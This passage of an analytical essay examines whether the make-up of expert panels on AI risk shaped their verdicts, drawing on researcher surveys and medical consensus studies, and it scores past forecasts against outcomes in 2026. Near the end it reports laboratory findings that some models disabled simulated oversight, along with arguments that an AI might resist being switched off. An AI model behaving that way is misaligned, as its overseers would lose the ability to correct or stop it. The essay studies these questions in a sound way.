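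Progress may still slow in a way that supports the panel's view, although the panel did not quite predict a slowdown. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also use computing power, and a company that already uses most of its computing power for them cannot keep multiplying the amount. If that limit is close, time horizons should start to grow more slowly, but they had not done so by November 2026.

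### "Not yet paying its way"

According to Constantin, the panel found that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms and was straining supplies of energy and fresh water. Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15 per cent of the gains on the American stock market in 2025. Yet the panel could not see AI's economic effect in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way".

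METR's result helps explain how this can be true of such capable systems. A model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time also fails half the time, so someone has to check each attempt. Suppose each check takes a person nine hours and a failed attempt is worthless. Two attempts then require 18 hours of checking and yield, on average, one finished job that would have taken a person 27 hours. That saves a third of the work, before computing costs. If each check takes 14 hours, there is no saving. Automatic checks, which programmers often have, would remove most of this work.

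Low returns are also poor evidence about catastrophic risk. Companies build data centres before they earn anything from them, and an AI that could help somebody make a weapon would be dangerous even if it never made a profit. Disappointed investors might even push companies to release systems sooner or give those systems more freedom to act.

### Who gets a say

The panel complains that AI is reshaping the lives of billions of people who have had little say in how companies develop and deploy it. A few American and Chinese organisations dominate the most advanced work. Governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security, but they agree on little about what to do. Critics of both Asilomar meetings had similarly complained that experts were deciding on the public's behalf. AI100 is open to the same criticism, since a committee of experts chooses the questions and recruits other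 experts to answer them.

The first coverage of the report was mostly descriptive. Smith reprinted the takeaways without comment. Constantin wrote in a headline that scaling was "running out of road", a stronger claim than the panel's view that developers are changing direction. In the Max Planck Society's *AI has become a major force shaping our world*, Rahwan discussed the growing concentration of power over AI, but he was a member of the panel rather than an outside reviewer.

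Constantin notes that Americans rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the week before AI100 published its report. Voters can use such measures to decide where a company builds its data centres, but not what it trains in them.

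## Did the choice of participants shape the verdicts?

Wallach and Allen complained in 2009 that the AAAI panel included nobody from machine ethics, and critics of later meetings named other groups they thought should have been invited. They reasonably suspected that different participants would have reached different conclusions. This is hard to test because organisers who changed the participants usually also changed the question, the drafting rule and the date.

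| Body | Who chose the members | Fields | Mandate and horizon | Drafting rule | Verdict on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | AAAI's president | Nearly all AI | Long-term effects, including loss of control | Chairs wrote the summary | "Overall skepticism" about loss of control |
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | Future of Life Institute | AI, existential risk, economics, law | Research directions, near and far | Three authors, with comments from participants | None, but the research is worth doing |
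| AI100, 2016 | Standing committee | Mostly AI, some law and social science | A North American city up to 2030 | Panel agreed on the main messages | No imminent threat |
| Asilomar, 2017 | Future of Life Institute | AI, industry, philosophy, economics, law | Principles, with no end date | 90 per cent support | Effort should match the expected impact |
| IDAIS, Venice, 2024 | The Dialogues' organisers | Senior AI scientists, with policy experts | Extreme risks | Scientists negotiated it at the meeting | Loss of control or misuse could be catastrophic |
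| AAAI panel, 2025 | AAAI's president | All AI | Where AI research is heading | Small teams wrote chapters | Serious problem, no estimate |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | Governments nominated advisers; a chair led the writers | AI, policy and others | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Chair had the last word | Current systems lack the abilities; opinion on the future "varies greatly" |
| UN panel, July 2026 | UN General Assembly | AI research, safety, policy, ethics | Civilian AI | "Broad consensus" | Gap between abilities and safeguards may lead to catastrophe |
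| AI100, November 2026 | Standing committee | Mostly AI | Standing questions | Panel wrote it | Risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are emerging |

The two most reassuring verdicts, from 2009 and 2016, came from panels that AI researchers had picked mainly from their own field. This is consistent with the choice of participants shaping the verdicts, but both panels also met when AI could do far less than it can now, and AI100 had told its panel to look no further than 2030. Nine bodies that differ in at least four ways are too few to separate the effects of those differences, so comparing pairs that have something in common helps.

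### Three comparisons between panels

The AI100 panel published its report in September 2016, and the guests at Asilomar voted on their principles four months later. The panel saw no cause for concern about an imminent threat, while the Asilomar guests wanted strict controls on self-improving systems. AI did not advance enough in those four months to explain the difference, but the people, the mandate or the drafting rule could still explain it.

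Each group's instructions probably shaped its verdict more than the choice of participants did. The Asilomar guests would presumably have written about self-driving cars and jobs if somebody had asked them to describe a city in 2030. The AI100 panel could have accepted most of the Asilomar principles, since the ones about catastrophe were mostly conditional.

The two texts clearly conflict only over AI's upper limits, where the AI100 panel went beyond its mandate and doubted that superhuman robots were possible. The choice of members might explain this, because the panel had nobody from the existential-risk institutes to object. However, the panel had also decided to give little weight to opinions it considered extreme, so a worried member might have lost the argument anyway.

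The AAAI sponsored both the 2009 and 2025 panels, which had the same number of members and almost the same mix of fields. In 2009, Horvitz and Selman reported scepticism about a large-scale loss of control, but in 2025, Conitzer and Russell set out the argument for expecting one. Sponsorship by a scientific society and a membership of AI researchers are therefore not enough to explain the 2009 panel's conclusions.

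Sixteen years of progress in AI, or the choice of one AI researcher over another, could still explain the difference between the 2009 and 2025 verdicts. Russell was not on the 2009 panel, and he may have made a large difference in 2025. But the 2009 panel included David McAllester, who believed in an intelligence explosion. The chairs left his opinion out of their summary, while Russell co-chaired his own chapter. In this case, who wrote the text seems to have mattered at least as much as who attended.

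The best way to rule out the choice of participants as a cause of differing verdicts is to follow the same people over time. Five people took part in both the 2009 panel and the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, where one of them, Selman, said that many AI researchers had changed their view of the warnings. Horvitz is a later and clearer case. In 2014 he told a newspaper that he was not convinced by warnings about machines escaping human control, but in 2023 he signed the statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

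These cases rule out the extreme version of the claim, that researchers' opinions are fixed and a verdict depends only on whom the organisers invite. They don't show how often researchers changed their minds. The five were only a fifth of the 2009 panel, and people who had grown worried had more reason to attend the Puerto Rico conference than people who had not. Andrew Ng, who was also on the 2009 panel, still could not see in 2023 how AI would drive humanity to extinction.

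### How different groups of experts answer

Surveys allow a more direct test, because researchers can ask several groups the same question. Müller and Bostrom did this with four groups in 2012 and 2013. One had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, whose speakers included well-known critics of the field. Another had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford and was committed to building general AI. The other two were a Greek association of published AI researchers and the 100 most cited authors in AI.

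The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50 per cent chance of such a system existing, and assigned probabilities adding up to 100 per cent to five possible long-run effects on humanity. In the table, the years are medians and the two columns on bad outcomes are averages.

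| Group | Replies | Year for a 50% chance | "On balance bad" | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 13% | 8% |

The groups differed much more about catastrophe than about anything else. Their median dates were within ten years of each other, and they gave similar chances of a moderately bad outcome, but the AGI group thought existential catastrophe four times as likely as the Greek researchers did. The choice of participants could therefore greatly change a panel's view of the worst case, though it would hardly change the forecast of when such machines might arrive.

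Part of the gap may come from what the groups expected after that date. The AGI group gave a median chance of 90 per cent that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within the following 30 years, compared with 50 per cent among the most cited authors.

The average for all respondents depends heavily on how many come from each group. If each group counts in proportion to its replies, the average chance of an existential catastrophe is

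(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) / 170 = 17 per cent.

(Müller and Bostrom report 18, perhaps because some respondents skipped the question.) Weighting the four groups equally lowers the average to 14 per cent. Weighting them by the number of people invited lowers it to 12 per cent, because the Greek association had the most members and the lowest response rate.

The effect would be larger on a small panel. If an organiser filled 20 seats with 15 people from the AGI conferences and 5 of the most cited authors, and each answered as their group did on average, the panel's average would be 20 per cent. With 5 people from the AGI conferences and 15 of the most cited authors, it would be 12 per cent.

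Even so, the same mix of people could produce reports that give readers opposite impressions of the panel's views. Suppose that 20 of 25 panellists put the chance of catastrophe at zero and the other five put it at 40 per cent. The average is 8 per cent, the same as among the most cited authors. The chairs could accurately report overall scepticism, since four in five members see no danger, or warn that the average estimate is about one in twelve.

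Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the causes of such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied, about one in ten. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for four of the statements were as follows:

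| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The averages for safety researchers probably come from only seven people, since all nine averages are multiples of one-seventh. Most of Field's safety researchers also came through the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. The size of the gaps is therefore uncertain, although a gap of two points on a five-point scale is large.

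Whether the mix of participants matters depends on the statement. All three groups agreed on average that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, as did 77 per cent of all respondents, so almost any panel could endorse that statement. A panel of industry researchers would be more likely than a panel of academics to endorse a statement that the risks are overstated, and a panel of safety researchers would reject it. Similarly, guests at Asilomar who disagreed about the size of the danger could agree that people should work to reduce it.

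Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Of his respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument about self-preservation and resources that Conitzer and Russell used. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

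In a small experiment, he also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages, including one by Russell on the alignment problem and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little for him to conclude that the reading had any effect. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's passage should have changed opinions noticeably, though a few minutes of reading is little exposure to the argument and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

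### The question can matter more than the people

The wording of a question can change answers by far more than the fourfold difference between Müller and Bostrom's groups. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an online post, describes a 2023 survey by the same institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. When respondents had to answer with a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When they had to fill in "1 in X" and saw the odds of some other events as examples, the median was about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. No plausible change of participants would shift a panel's median that much. The gap also suggests that many people have no stable number in mind, so the number a panel publishes may reflect the format of its questionnaire.

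Researchers also give a different impression when nobody asks them about extinction. For UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team put an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", to more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. The centre's answer to its own title is that they mostly are not. Yet when AI Impacts asked a similar population directly about extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, the median estimate was about 5 per cent, according to AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

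The two results are compatible, because the same person may think extinction possible but worry most about a harm they see every day. So a panel that has to name pressing dangers will write about everyday harms, as the 2021 AI100 panel mostly did, while one that has to discuss extreme risks will sound more alarmed, as the Dialogues on AI Safety did.

The most recent evidence is about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in an autumn 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the AAAI survey published in March 2025, 70 per cent of respondents opposed halting research on AGI until people could fully control it.

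Opinion may have changed a great deal in the 18 months between these two figures, but the surveys also asked different questions. A person who opposes a halt but favours a slower pace would count as a sceptic in the AAAI survey and among the worried in the autumn survey. A majority of replies also may not be a majority of the field. If one person in ten replies, as happened to Field, then 55 per cent of the replies represent 5.5 per cent of the people invited, and the majority view among them depends on what the other 90 per cent think.

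### Evidence from medical panels

The effect of a panel's membership is easier to study in medicine, where organisers have given the same task to panels with different members. In 1990 and 1991 RAND, an American research institute, asked two panels of nine people when spinal manipulation is appropriate for low back pain. One panel included both medical doctors and chiropractors, and the other had only chiropractors, who use the treatment themselves. Each member rated a long list of clinical situations on a nine-point scale, first alone and then again at a panel meeting. *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain* (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, 1992) reports the all-chiropractor panel's ratings of 1,570 situations.

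*Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter et al., 1995) compared a panel of chiropractors with a mixed panel. The chiropractors were more likely to rate their own treatment as appropriate in a given situation, but both panels rated it inappropriate more often than appropriate. The choice of members therefore shifted the result but did not reverse it.

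The study is less conclusive than its size suggests. Nine people rating 1,570 situations produce 14,130 ratings in each round, but one unusually enthusiastic member affects a ninth of them. There was only one panel of each kind, so part of the difference between them could come from the particular chiropractors and doctors who took part.

*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) examined 22 studies that compared people within groups and 30 that compared groups with each other. Practitioners who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than practitioners who do not perform it. Members of groups that had to meet performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence that participants' characteristics, other than specialty, influenced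 the judgements, and no clear pattern by country. They recommended panels that mix specialties.

Among the newest panels, the UN's has members from all five of the UN's regional groups, and 30 governments nominated advisers to the first Safety Report. In medicine, balancing nationalities would have changed the result less than balancing specialties. If that also holds for AI, the mix of specialties matters more for these panels too. But governments compete over AI in a way that they don't over treatments for back pain, so nationality may well matter more than it did in medicine.

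The direction of the medical bias is harder to apply to AI. AI researchers, like chiropractors, make a living from the practice under review, so a panel of them should be somewhat too favourable to AI research. People at AI companies should also be too critical of proposed safety rules, as doctors are of performance criteria they have to meet. But the same bias should make people who work on AI safety too favourable to safety research. The medical studies therefore give some support to both sides' suspicions about each other.

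The medical studies are less useful on the central question of how likely an AI catastrophe is, because their panels judged when to use a treatment. Doctors can check those judgments against thousands of patients, whereas an AI catastrophe has never happened. People presumably rely more on the habits of their field when evidence is scarce, so specialty may affect estimates of AI catastrophe more than it affects medical judgments. Müller and Bostrom's fourfold gap is consistent with that.

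The medical researchers also had data that AI panels rarely release. In *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997) used the final ratings of a panel's nine members to study how its make-up was related to its conclusions about surgery on the aorta. The organisers of Asilomar in 2017 collected a vote on every version of every principle. If they had published the results by field, readers could have seen whether economists and AI researchers voted differently.

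### Do AI researchers have an interest in reassurance?

Some people suspect that AI researchers play down the danger because they might lose funding or face government restrictions if the public took it seriously. The best evidence for this from the panels is the 2009 subgroup's advice to tell outsiders that radical outcomes were unlikely, which the interim report passed on without giving the reasons. Field's results also support this suspicion, since his industry respondents agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated.

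Horvitz could have ended up with a sceptical panel in 2009 without picking sceptics. Müller and Bostrom reprint a poll of an audience that included many prominent AI researchers, taken at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking the 50th anniversary of the field's founding meeting there. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 50 of the 123 people who answered chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". If an organiser had drawn 25 names at random from that audience, a majority would almost certainly have held one of those two views. The 2009 panel may have been wrong, but it was probably about as sceptical as the field in general.

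It is still possible that the whole field was protecting itself, but academic researchers explain their caution differently. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher describes an event that FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, held in October 2026. Topics ranged as far as stopping a future AI from sending out space probes to take over most of the universe. The academics disliked such speculation because their field had gained a bad reputation in the "AI winters", an explanation that Conitzer and Russell had also given in 2025.

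This is a kind of self-interest, since it protects a reputation. But it works against exciting forecasts as much as frightening ones, so it doesn't fit well with the charge that researchers want to protect their funding. The same writer adds that some academics, when asked, say AI will surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but otherwise seem to live as before. A panel of such people might write a calm report while privately expecting enormous changes.

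The charge, at least in its simple form, fits the AI companies of 2026 even less well, because some of the people with the most money at stake in AI were warning about its dangers. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) records that in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its most advanced systems, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent.

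A suspicious reader could reply that the warnings posed little risk to the companies. The employees asked for tools that would make a slowdown across all companies possible, not for their own employers to stop. A company that slows down alone could lose customers to its rivals, but a slowdown that applies equally to everyone leaves each company's market share where it was. Employees therefore risk little by supporting joint restraint, and their support is weaker evidence of alarm than a decision to resign would be. But someone whose main interest was in reassuring the public would not have signed at all.

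### Do safety funders select the worried?

The opposite charge is that a small number of donors, who fear that AI will destroy humanity, pay for the conferences, grants and fellowships on the subject. People who share the fear get careers and invitations, while people who doubt it work on something else and never appear on the panels. The panelists' agreement would then reflect donors' spending more than expert opinion.

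There is plenty of evidence of selection among participants. About one guest in six at Asilomar in 2017 had won a grant from the institute that organised it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of volunteer forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. According to Field, only about 40 per cent of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of catastrophe that high. A panel recruited from the forecasters would be far more worried than one recruited from researchers who publish conference papers.

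Funding can produce such a group either by making people worried or by bringing together people who already are. Field's reading experiment is slight evidence for the second explanation, since a short exposure to the arguments barely changed anyone's views. The explanation affects how much weight the group's opinion deserves, because agreement among fellows who were worried before they applied adds almost no information. If the fellowships instead changed the minds of people who started out neutral, the reason could be either good arguments or career incentives.

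Defenders of the safety researchers can answer that the worry does not depend on the donors, because it long predates them. Müller and Bostrom quote a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973, when nobody was giving grants for AI safety. Of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

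People whom no safety funder selected also take the risk seriously. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the organisation has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and defends its methods against critics. AI Impacts received money from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, so a critic could suspect bias in its choice of questions. There is less reason to suspect its choice of participants, because Field describes the sample as thousands of authors from a general machine-learning conference. Their median answer of 5 per cent is still a very large risk for a technology that companies are building as fast as they can.

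Donors probably did not create the concern, but they may have made it look more common and more intense than it is. If the median AI author puts the risk at 5 per cent and the members of a panel put it at 25, the panel will probably write a more urgent text than the field as a whole would. By the same reasoning, a panel without worried members, such as AI100's in 2016, is likely to write a less urgent one.

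Organisers can also end up with an unrepresentative meeting without meaning to. Suppose they invite 100 researchers who represent the field, 20 of them worried and 80 not. If the worried accept at the rate at which Müller and Bostrom's AGI group answered the survey (65 per cent) and the others at the rate of the Greek association (10 per cent), 13 worried researchers and eight others will attend, making the worried 62 per cent of the meeting.

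Some people decline to take part on principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, calling it a waste of time and any discussion of imminent superintelligence "misguided". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 people at random from those who had not replied and urged them by personal email to respond. The three who did expected human-level machines somewhat earlier, on average, than the rest of their groups. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Dreyfus's objection, but the other 25 still did not reply.

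## How the panels' judgements have held up

The committee that ran the first AI100 study expected people to check its forecasts. It wrote in the preface to the 2016 report that it hoped later readers would learn from "both its failures and successes" in predicting AI's path.

Most of the panels made few claims that readers can check. The Asilomar principles of 2017, for example, contain no dates or probabilities. The ten claims in the table come from the AAAI panel of 2009, the poll at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, and the AI100 reports of 2016 and 2021. All ten are about what AI can do and how people use it. The panels' judgements about catastrophe need separate treatment because nothing has happened yet that could test them.

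| Year | Claim | Horizon | By December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | People could use AI for malicious ends, but had not yet done so | "One day" | Scammers and propagandists use it | Right |
| 2015 | Human-level AI will arrive in 2045 (median answer) | 2045 | Not yet | Still open |
| 2016 | Self-driving transport will "soon be commonplace" | Soon, and by 2030 | People still drive on most trips | Wrong about "soon" |
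| 2016 | Nobody is likely to build machines with self-sustaining long-term goals | "Near future" | AI agents do long tasks, but people set the goals | Still open |
| 2016 | AI will probably not fully automate radiology | 15 years | Radiologists still have jobs | Still open |
| 2016 | AI will replace tasks rather than jobs | "Near term" | No large effect on employment | Right |
| 2016 | People will do complex reasoning and creative work better than machines | None | AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics | Wrong about reasoning |
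| 2021 | Language models lack deep understanding, which "fundamentally" limits their use in sensitive work | None | The same mathematical results | Wrong about later models |
| 2021 | AI may never become general without closer ties to the physical world | None | Nobody has built fully general AI either way | Still open |
| 2021 | Robust general learning will probably need symbolic reasoning | None | Neural networks have kept improving, sometimes with symbolic tools | Still open |

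### Too early on cars, too late on language

The 2009 claim about misuse was right, but fairly safe. Horvitz and Selman knew of no malicious use of AI at the time, but they imagined software that would study a person for a long time, through many channels, and then secretly do something harmful. By 2021 people were using AI-made images for identity theft and "revenge porn", according to AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?*, and the AAAI's 2025 panel described scammers who change their faces during live calls. It is harder to know whether anyone has carried out the kind of attack Horvitz and Selman imagined, because a successful one might never be discovered.

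The 2016 panel made its boldest forecasts about transport. Its members cited a prediction that people would widely adopt self-driving cars by 2020, and they expected traffic jams and parking problems to disappear within 15 years. In 2021 the next panel conceded that such optimistic predictions "have failed to materialize". AI100 explained that driving was harder and more expensive to automate than people had anticipated because it requires exceptional safety in complicated surroundings. By then, driverless cars were operating in Phoenix, where the weather and roads are easy, and outside Beijing, where remote drivers could take over. Robotaxis have since spread to more American cities. Four years remain, but an end to traffic jams by 2030 looks unachievable.

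People in the industry did no better. According to Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?*, the president of the taxi company Lyft claimed in 2016 that most of its rides would be in fully autonomous cars. Elon Musk warned in 2019 that it was "financially insane" to buy anything but a fully self-driving Tesla.

The panels underestimated AI in language and reasoning. The 2016 panel expected people to concentrate on tasks that machines cannot do as well, such as complex reasoning and creative expression. The 2021 panel recognized that readers often took passages written by language models for human work, but thought the models' lack of deep understanding limited their usefulness.

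AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?* lists winning a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad, a contest for school students, and making mathematical discoveries as problems still unsolved in 2021. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). On mathematical discoveries, Benjamin Todd writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, in September 2026. By October it had solved hundreds of other important problems.

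The 2021 claim about language models was a fair description of the models of the day, so calling it "wrong" is slightly harsh. But the word "fundamentally" suggests a lasting limit, and research mathematics is a severe test of such a limit because one bad step can ruin a proof. The panel is easier to defend on "sensitive applications", because a hospital may need more than a model that is excellent most of the time.

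The AI100 panel's remark that AI would "perhaps" never become general without closer ties to the physical world is almost impossible to refute because of the "perhaps". Recent results count against it somewhat, since models without bodies can prove theorems. But proving theorems is different from knowing what happens when someone pulls a tablecloth, and the panel had that kind of physical knowledge in mind when it wrote about common sense.

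The claim about symbolic reasoning is open for another reason. Todd attributes recent progress to training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before answering, and software that lets models work as agents. None of these is symbolic AI in the old sense, but the agent software can give a model access to symbolic tools, such as programs that check proofs. A defender of the claim could count that as the predicted combination.

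The 2016 panel did well on radiology. Its members pointed out that the difficult part is deciding whether a slightly darker smudge in the liver might be cancer, not telling a liver from a kidney. They also noted the strict regulations and expected AI to help with sorting and second checks while a radiologist still looked at the images. Geoffrey Hinton knew far more about neural networks than most of them, but he forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, which AI Forecast Ledger marks as a miss. Knowing how a hospital works seems to have been more useful here than knowing how quickly the algorithms were improving.

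The claim about long-term goals matters most, because the panel gave it as a reason for seeing no imminent threat. AI agents can now complete some tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. The 2026 Singapore agenda mentions agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs, which is close to being literally "self-sustaining". But people start these agents and choose their goals. The panel was right if "near future" meant five years, but if it meant the whole period up to 2030, the claim is still open and looks much less likely to hold than it did.

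### How other forecasters did

Todd scored forecasts against AI progress in the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd thinks someone who expected whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

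| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
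| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most people about the two tests but still greatly underestimated progress. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem, and their median answer was about 2054. It seems to have taken 21 months. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

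He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he assumed it would partly return to its earlier pace. He had also misread test scores. If a model's score rises from 2 to 4 per cent, steady progress may mean that the score keeps doubling. Four more doublings would take it to 64 per cent, while someone who expected a gain of two points each time would have predicted 12.

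This weakly suggests that the 2015 poll's median of 2045 was too late, but solving famous problems is only a small part of human-level ability. AI has also not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as Todd and most forecasters expected. The 2016 panel had said much the same about jobs.

His review has weaknesses. Todd was assessing his own work, and he had published an article in March 2025 arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so fast progress supports his case. The questions are also related. If AI improves faster than people expect, they will underestimate its progress in mathematics and programming as well as its revenue, so all five errors may come from a single misjudgement about the pace of progress.

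"Almost everyone" is also too strong. Epoch AI scored forecasts by a group of volunteers. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They expected 60 per cent on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the best system reached 72.6. Their forecast for the Cybench test was 20 percentage points too low. In mathematics, the volunteers expected more by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026.

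The AI100 panels consisted mostly of AI experts, and the 2021 panel erred in the same direction as the experts in Todd's review. The comparison is rough, because Todd scored numerical forecasts and the panels wrote prose. Prose forecasts can still include dates. In August 2021, a month before the second AI100 report came out, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published the essay "What 2026 Looks Like". He has since evaluated it, according to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The panel's answer on general AI gives no year, so its members can't evaluate it in the same way.

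### Scoring vague words with hindsight

A report's score can depend on which claims are checked. The 2016 report contains dozens of forecasts. If 20 out of 40 turned out to be right, a friendly critic could pick ten correct ones and a hostile critic ten wrong ones, both quoting it accurately. The table above is open to the same objection, because anyone reading the old reports in 2026 knows that language models succeeded and will notice the sentences that doubted them.

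In one existing scorecard, Todd concluded that most people expected too little of AI. Another, AI Forecast Ledger, follows 12 of the most prominent public predictions and had settled five of them by August 2026. The forecast of an Olympiad medal was correct. The other four were too optimistic, including forecasts that by the end of 2025 AI would be smarter than any human and would write 90 per cent of code. The two findings are compatible because people who make prominent predictions tend to be the optimists.

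Scoring a forecast only as right or wrong also leaves out the size of the error. The UN panel reported in July 2026 that developers were using AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. The 90 per cent forecast was therefore wrong about the date, but people who acted on it would have been better prepared than people who dismissed it.

Easy predictions can also improve a panel's score. The 2016 panel did not expect drones that fly, swim and drive to become a common means of transport by 2030. It will almost certainly be right, but that prediction took little foresight.

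Some forecasts cannot be clearly scored. The 2016 panel wrote that AI would advance "gradually—not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", but added in the same passage that small improvements could occasionally lead to "game-changing applications". Readers can judge this forecast wrong or right depending on whether they see ChatGPT as a sudden leap or as the result of years of steady improvement. Even a clear miss is weak evidence against a panel that only said "likely", since a careful forecaster who calls events 70 per cent likely should be wrong about three times in ten.

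### Catastrophe

AI has not caused a catastrophe in the years since the AAAI panel met in 2009. This fits that panel's scepticism about a large-scale loss of control and the 2016 panel's view that no threat was imminent, but it would be almost as likely if the risk were high enough to worry about.

Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 1 per cent in every year since 2009. The chance of getting through 17 years without one would still have been 0.99¹⁷, or 84 per cent. Now take someone who in 2009 thought it equally likely that the yearly risk was 1 per cent and that it was zero. After 17 quiet years, that person should put the probability of the 1 per cent figure at

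0.84 / (0.84 + 1) = 46 per cent,

down from 50. The quiet years have barely changed the answer, although a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century. They do count heavily against very high estimates. If the risk had been 20 per cent a year, the chance of 17 quiet years would have been only about 2 per cent.

Even the small drop from 50 to 46 per cent overstates the evidence for the sceptics' view, because the AI systems of 2010 could hardly have caused a catastrophe whatever their designers did. If only the last three years were a real test, the figure falls only to 49 per cent. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody would survive to record that the reassuring panels were wrong.

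The same arithmetic applies to the people who issued warnings. If a panel puts the risk at 1 per cent a year, decades could pass without the event and not refute the estimate, so the panel's members deserve no credit for not having been refuted. Laboratory experiments are a partial test of their reasoning. The Puerto Rico agenda of 2015 argued that an AI might resist being switched off, and by 2026 some models had disabled simulated oversight. This supports the argument under rather artificial conditions, but it does not show how often such resistance would occur outside a laboratory or how much harm it would do.

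The panels of 2009 and 2016 also based their reassurance on limits that AI has since passed. The 2016 panel stressed that each use of AI required years of specialised work and that nobody had a general-purpose system. People now use one model to write code, translate letters and prove theorems. Campbell reported in *New Scientist* in 2009 that most of the AAAI panel's members doubted that an intelligence explosion was near, because no existing project looked likely to produce self-improving systems. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Sceptics in 2026 can still cite newer evidence, such as the Safety Report's finding in February that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control.
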